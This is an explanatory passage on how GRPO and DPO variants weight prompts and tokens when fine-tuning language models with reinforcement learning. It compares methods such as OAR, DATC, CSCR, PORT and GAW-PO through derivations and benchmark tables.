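GRPO gives every token in an answer equal credit, which makes each update noisier but doesn't make it point the wrong way on average. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this a failure of credit assignment, because filler words get as much credit as the step that solved the problem. By their own derivation, however, GRPO is REINFORCE with a particular baseline, and REINFORCE has the right gradient on average. If a filler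 word has no bearing on success, GRPO raises its probability in correct answers and lowers it in wrong ones, and these changes cancel over many samples.

The sizes of GRPO's advantages matter mainly between prompts. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of a prompt's sampled answers that are correct (a different quantity from the probability ratio $\rho_t$). Each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$, and correct answers make up a fraction $\rho$ of the group, so their average contribution is

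$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} = \sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

The wrong answers contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. As Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) show in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the update for a prompt is therefore the average gradient of its correct answers minus that of its wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. Without the division by the standard deviation, the weight is $\rho(1-\rho)$. For groups of eight:

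| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Prompt weight in GRPO | Weight without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every correct answer has a reward of 1, but its advantage falls from +2.65 to zero as the model gets better at the problem. The prompt weight falls to zero once the model always solves a prompt, much as the DPO weight shrinks on a pair the model has learned. Unlike the DPO weight, it also falls to zero when the model always fails. Sampling noise extends this to problems the model sometimes solves, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets all eight answers wrong 43% of the time.

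Heckel and colleagues tried weights that favour hard prompts. One of them, Linear-REINFORCE, has a prompt weight of $1-\rho$. When every answer in a group is wrong, it gives each answer an advantage of −1, so the group provides purely negative learning instead of nothing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 2.5%. The weightings that favoured hard prompts reached about 80%, while GRPO and equal weighting both reached about 74%. The gain therefore seems to come from favouring hard prompts over easy ones, and not just from weakening GRPO's preference for intermediate ones.

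The choice of weighting made no meaningful difference for two models that already solved 30% to 40% of their training problems. The prompt weight apparently matters most when many problems are still almost too hard for the model to solve.

### Redistributing credit within a response

Several methods from 2026 keep GRPO's single advantage $A$ and divide it unevenly among the tokens:

$$\tilde{A}_t = w_t A, \qquad w_t \ge 0, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t w_t = 1$$

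This is loss reweighting in the strict sense, because the response's sign and average weight stay the same. These methods can therefore only push a bad token in a successful response up less; they can't push it down, as a critic can.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces outcome-grounded advantage reshaping (OAR), which gives extra weight to tokens with a large effect on the final answer and less to those with little effect. Its more accurate version, OAR-P, replaces each token in turn with a blank and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. This takes one additional pass through the model for every token, so another version, OAR-G, reduces the computation by estimating the effects from a single gradient calculation.

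Direction-aware token credit assignment (DATC) instead uses the reward model's gradient to estimate $d_t$, the effect on the reward of making token $t$ more likely (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*). The weights are proportional to $e^{A d_t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven they are. In a good response, the most weight goes to tokens that should raise the reward if made more likely, and in a bad response it goes to tokens that should lower it. In one training example, the model had named a search engine from clues that didn't identify it, and DATC pushed the word "Google" down more than the words around it.

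Both studies ran a control that weighted tokens unevenly but at random. The OAR control drew each token's weight between 0 and 1. The DATC control shuffled the method's own weights among the positions in each response, which is stricter because it keeps the same set of weights.

| Method and test | GRPO | Random or shuffled weights | Informed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAR-P, Qwen2.5-7B, average on mathematics | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.7 |
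| OAR-P, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average on mathematics | 57.3 | 56.8 | 59.5 |
| DATC, Qwen3-14B-Base, AlpacaEval | 37.4 | 32.6 | 49.6 |
| DATC, Qwen3-14B-Base, Arena-Hard | 28.5 | 27.0 | 39.3 |

Uneven weights alone didn't help in any of these tests, and in the DATC experiment they seem to have done some harm. The benefit depended on matching the weights to the right tokens. The experiments on advantage thirds lack this kind of evidence.

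DATC's advantage over GRPO was large on Qwen3-14B-Base but negligible on the instruction-tuned version, where the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 72.8% to 73.7% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across seeds. Poorly chosen weights can also be worse than using no weights. When Hu and colleagues kept the sizes of the two gradients behind $d_t$ but ignored whether they pointed the same way, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 1.5%, below the untrained model's 6.7%.

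### Whether sensitive tokens deserve more credit or less

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion from OAR. They take a response the model has already written and recompute the probability of each token after adding one of two messages to the prompt. One message calls the solution correct and brilliant, and the other calls it wrong and incoherent. They call a token sensitive if either message changes its log-probability by at least 0.05.

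The two messages pushed a token's probability in the same direction for 91% to 96% of the tokens they both affected. If the model were using the messages to judge individual steps, they should often push in opposite directions. The most affected tokens were words such as "But", "So" and "Wait", while digits and mathematical symbols hardly changed. He and colleagues conclude that a token's sensitivity to the messages is a poor guide to whether a step was right. Their method, CSCR, cuts the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% and rescales the rest to keep the average weight at 1.

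CSCR raised average accuracy across five mathematics competitions from GRPO's 49.0% to 53.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 71.2% to 73.3% for Qwen3-4B. These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change. Only about 15% to 18% of tokens were sensitive in the initial analysis, so the other tokens would gain less than 4% in weight.

The comparison between raising and lowering the weights also supports the paper's conclusion less firmly than the paper suggests. Raising the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% improved on GRPO too, though by less than lowering it. Allowing cuts of 50% or more made training collapse, and increases of that size raised entropy with little benefit. A shuffled control like DATC's would show how much of the gain depends on which tokens lose weight.

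OAR and CSCR disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because OAR measures how much the final answer depends on a token, while CSCR measures how much a token's own probability depends on a message about the outcome. A digit in a calculation can score high on OAR's measure and low on CSCR's, and both methods then give it relatively more credit. Computing both scores on the same responses would show how often this happens.

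A method for models that reason about images conflicts more clearly with CSCR. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought*, give more weight to tokens whose internal representations resemble those of the image, and increase that weight where the model is uncertain. They found that uncertain tokens were often words that mark a change or check in the reasoning, which are similar to the words that CSCR gives less weight. On geometry and logic problems, their method beat GRPO by 3.7 points with one model and 3.5 with another. Because the method combines uncertainty with resemblance to the image, this result doesn't show that such words deserve more credit in text-only reasoning.

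The sign of a token's advantage appears to matter far more than modest changes in its size. In another experiment, He and colleagues told the model the correct answer and measured how each token's probability changed. For the tokens that changed most, they used the direction of the change to set the sign. This reversed the sign for between 1.5% and 5% of tokens, depending on which of three thresholds they used. All three versions collapsed within about 30 updates, with the model endlessly repeating words such as "the" and "but". A critic also assigns signs token by token, so its usefulness depends on those signs being right.

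### Token weights in preference pairs

Researchers have added token weights to DPO for similar reasons. A rejected response may contain correct steps, and ordinary DPO pushes down the probability of every token in it.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) targets mislabelled pairs. It compares the tokens at the same position in the two responses, ranking their probabilities against all the tokens in the batch. Where the rejected token ranks far above the preferred one, PORT treats the label as suspect and lowers the weight at that position. DPO does the reverse for whole pairs, giving a pair more weight when its implicit reward is higher for the rejected response.

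In the theory behind PORT, pairs that are likely to be mislabelled and have large gradients get the least weight. The analysis assumes that swapping the two responses wouldn't change a token's weight, but the weight PORT uses depends on the gap in rank, which changes sign when they swap. PORT also compares tokens by position, although two responses rarely make the same point at, for example, the fiftieth token. The paper reports better results on Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm than methods that weight whole pairs, but its theorem doesn't explain this improvement.

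GAW-PO addresses the likelihood displacement that Yuan and colleagues traced to overlapping gradients. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compute a gradient for each rejected token and take its dot product with the gradient of the preferred response, and with the average gradient of all preferred responses. The larger of the two is the token's score $s_t$. A high score means that pushing the token down would also push down preferred behaviour, so the token gets a lower weight:

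$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_u |s_u|}\right)$$

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the token that conflicts most with the preferred response is penalised over a quarter less than usual. GAW-PO therefore weakens negative learning on every token as well as redistributing it between tokens, and either change could improve the model.

The earlier example of overlapping gradients shows how the two effects combine. The preferred response's gradient had a squared length of 4 and an inner product of 5 with the rejected response's, so ordinary DPO lowered the preferred response's log-probability by 1. Suppose the 5 comes from three rejected tokens that contribute 6, 1 and −2, and ignore the average over other responses. Holding the DPO weight fixed, the change in the preferred response's log-probability would be:

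| Weights on the three rejected tokens | Change |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (ordinary DPO) | −1.0 |
| 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 (same average as GAW-PO) | +1.8 |
| 0.27, 0.46, 0.58 (GAW-PO) | +3.1 |

In this example, damping alone accounts for over two thirds of the improvement, and choosing which tokens to spare accounts for the rest. In real training, the weights would also strengthen positive learning, as the gate in gated DPO does.

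Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and general knowledge. With $\beta = 0.1$, GAW-PO averaged 42.0, compared with 41.3 for the next-best method and 41.0 for DPO. The difference was much larger at small values of $\beta$. DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.8.

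Weaker negative learning would be expected to help at such small values, which let the model move further from the reference. That is not the whole explanation, because training with uniform or random weights, both with the same average as GAW-PO's, did worse than training with the gradient-based weights. Choosing which rejected tokens to penalise less therefore has a benefit beyond that of penalising all of them less.
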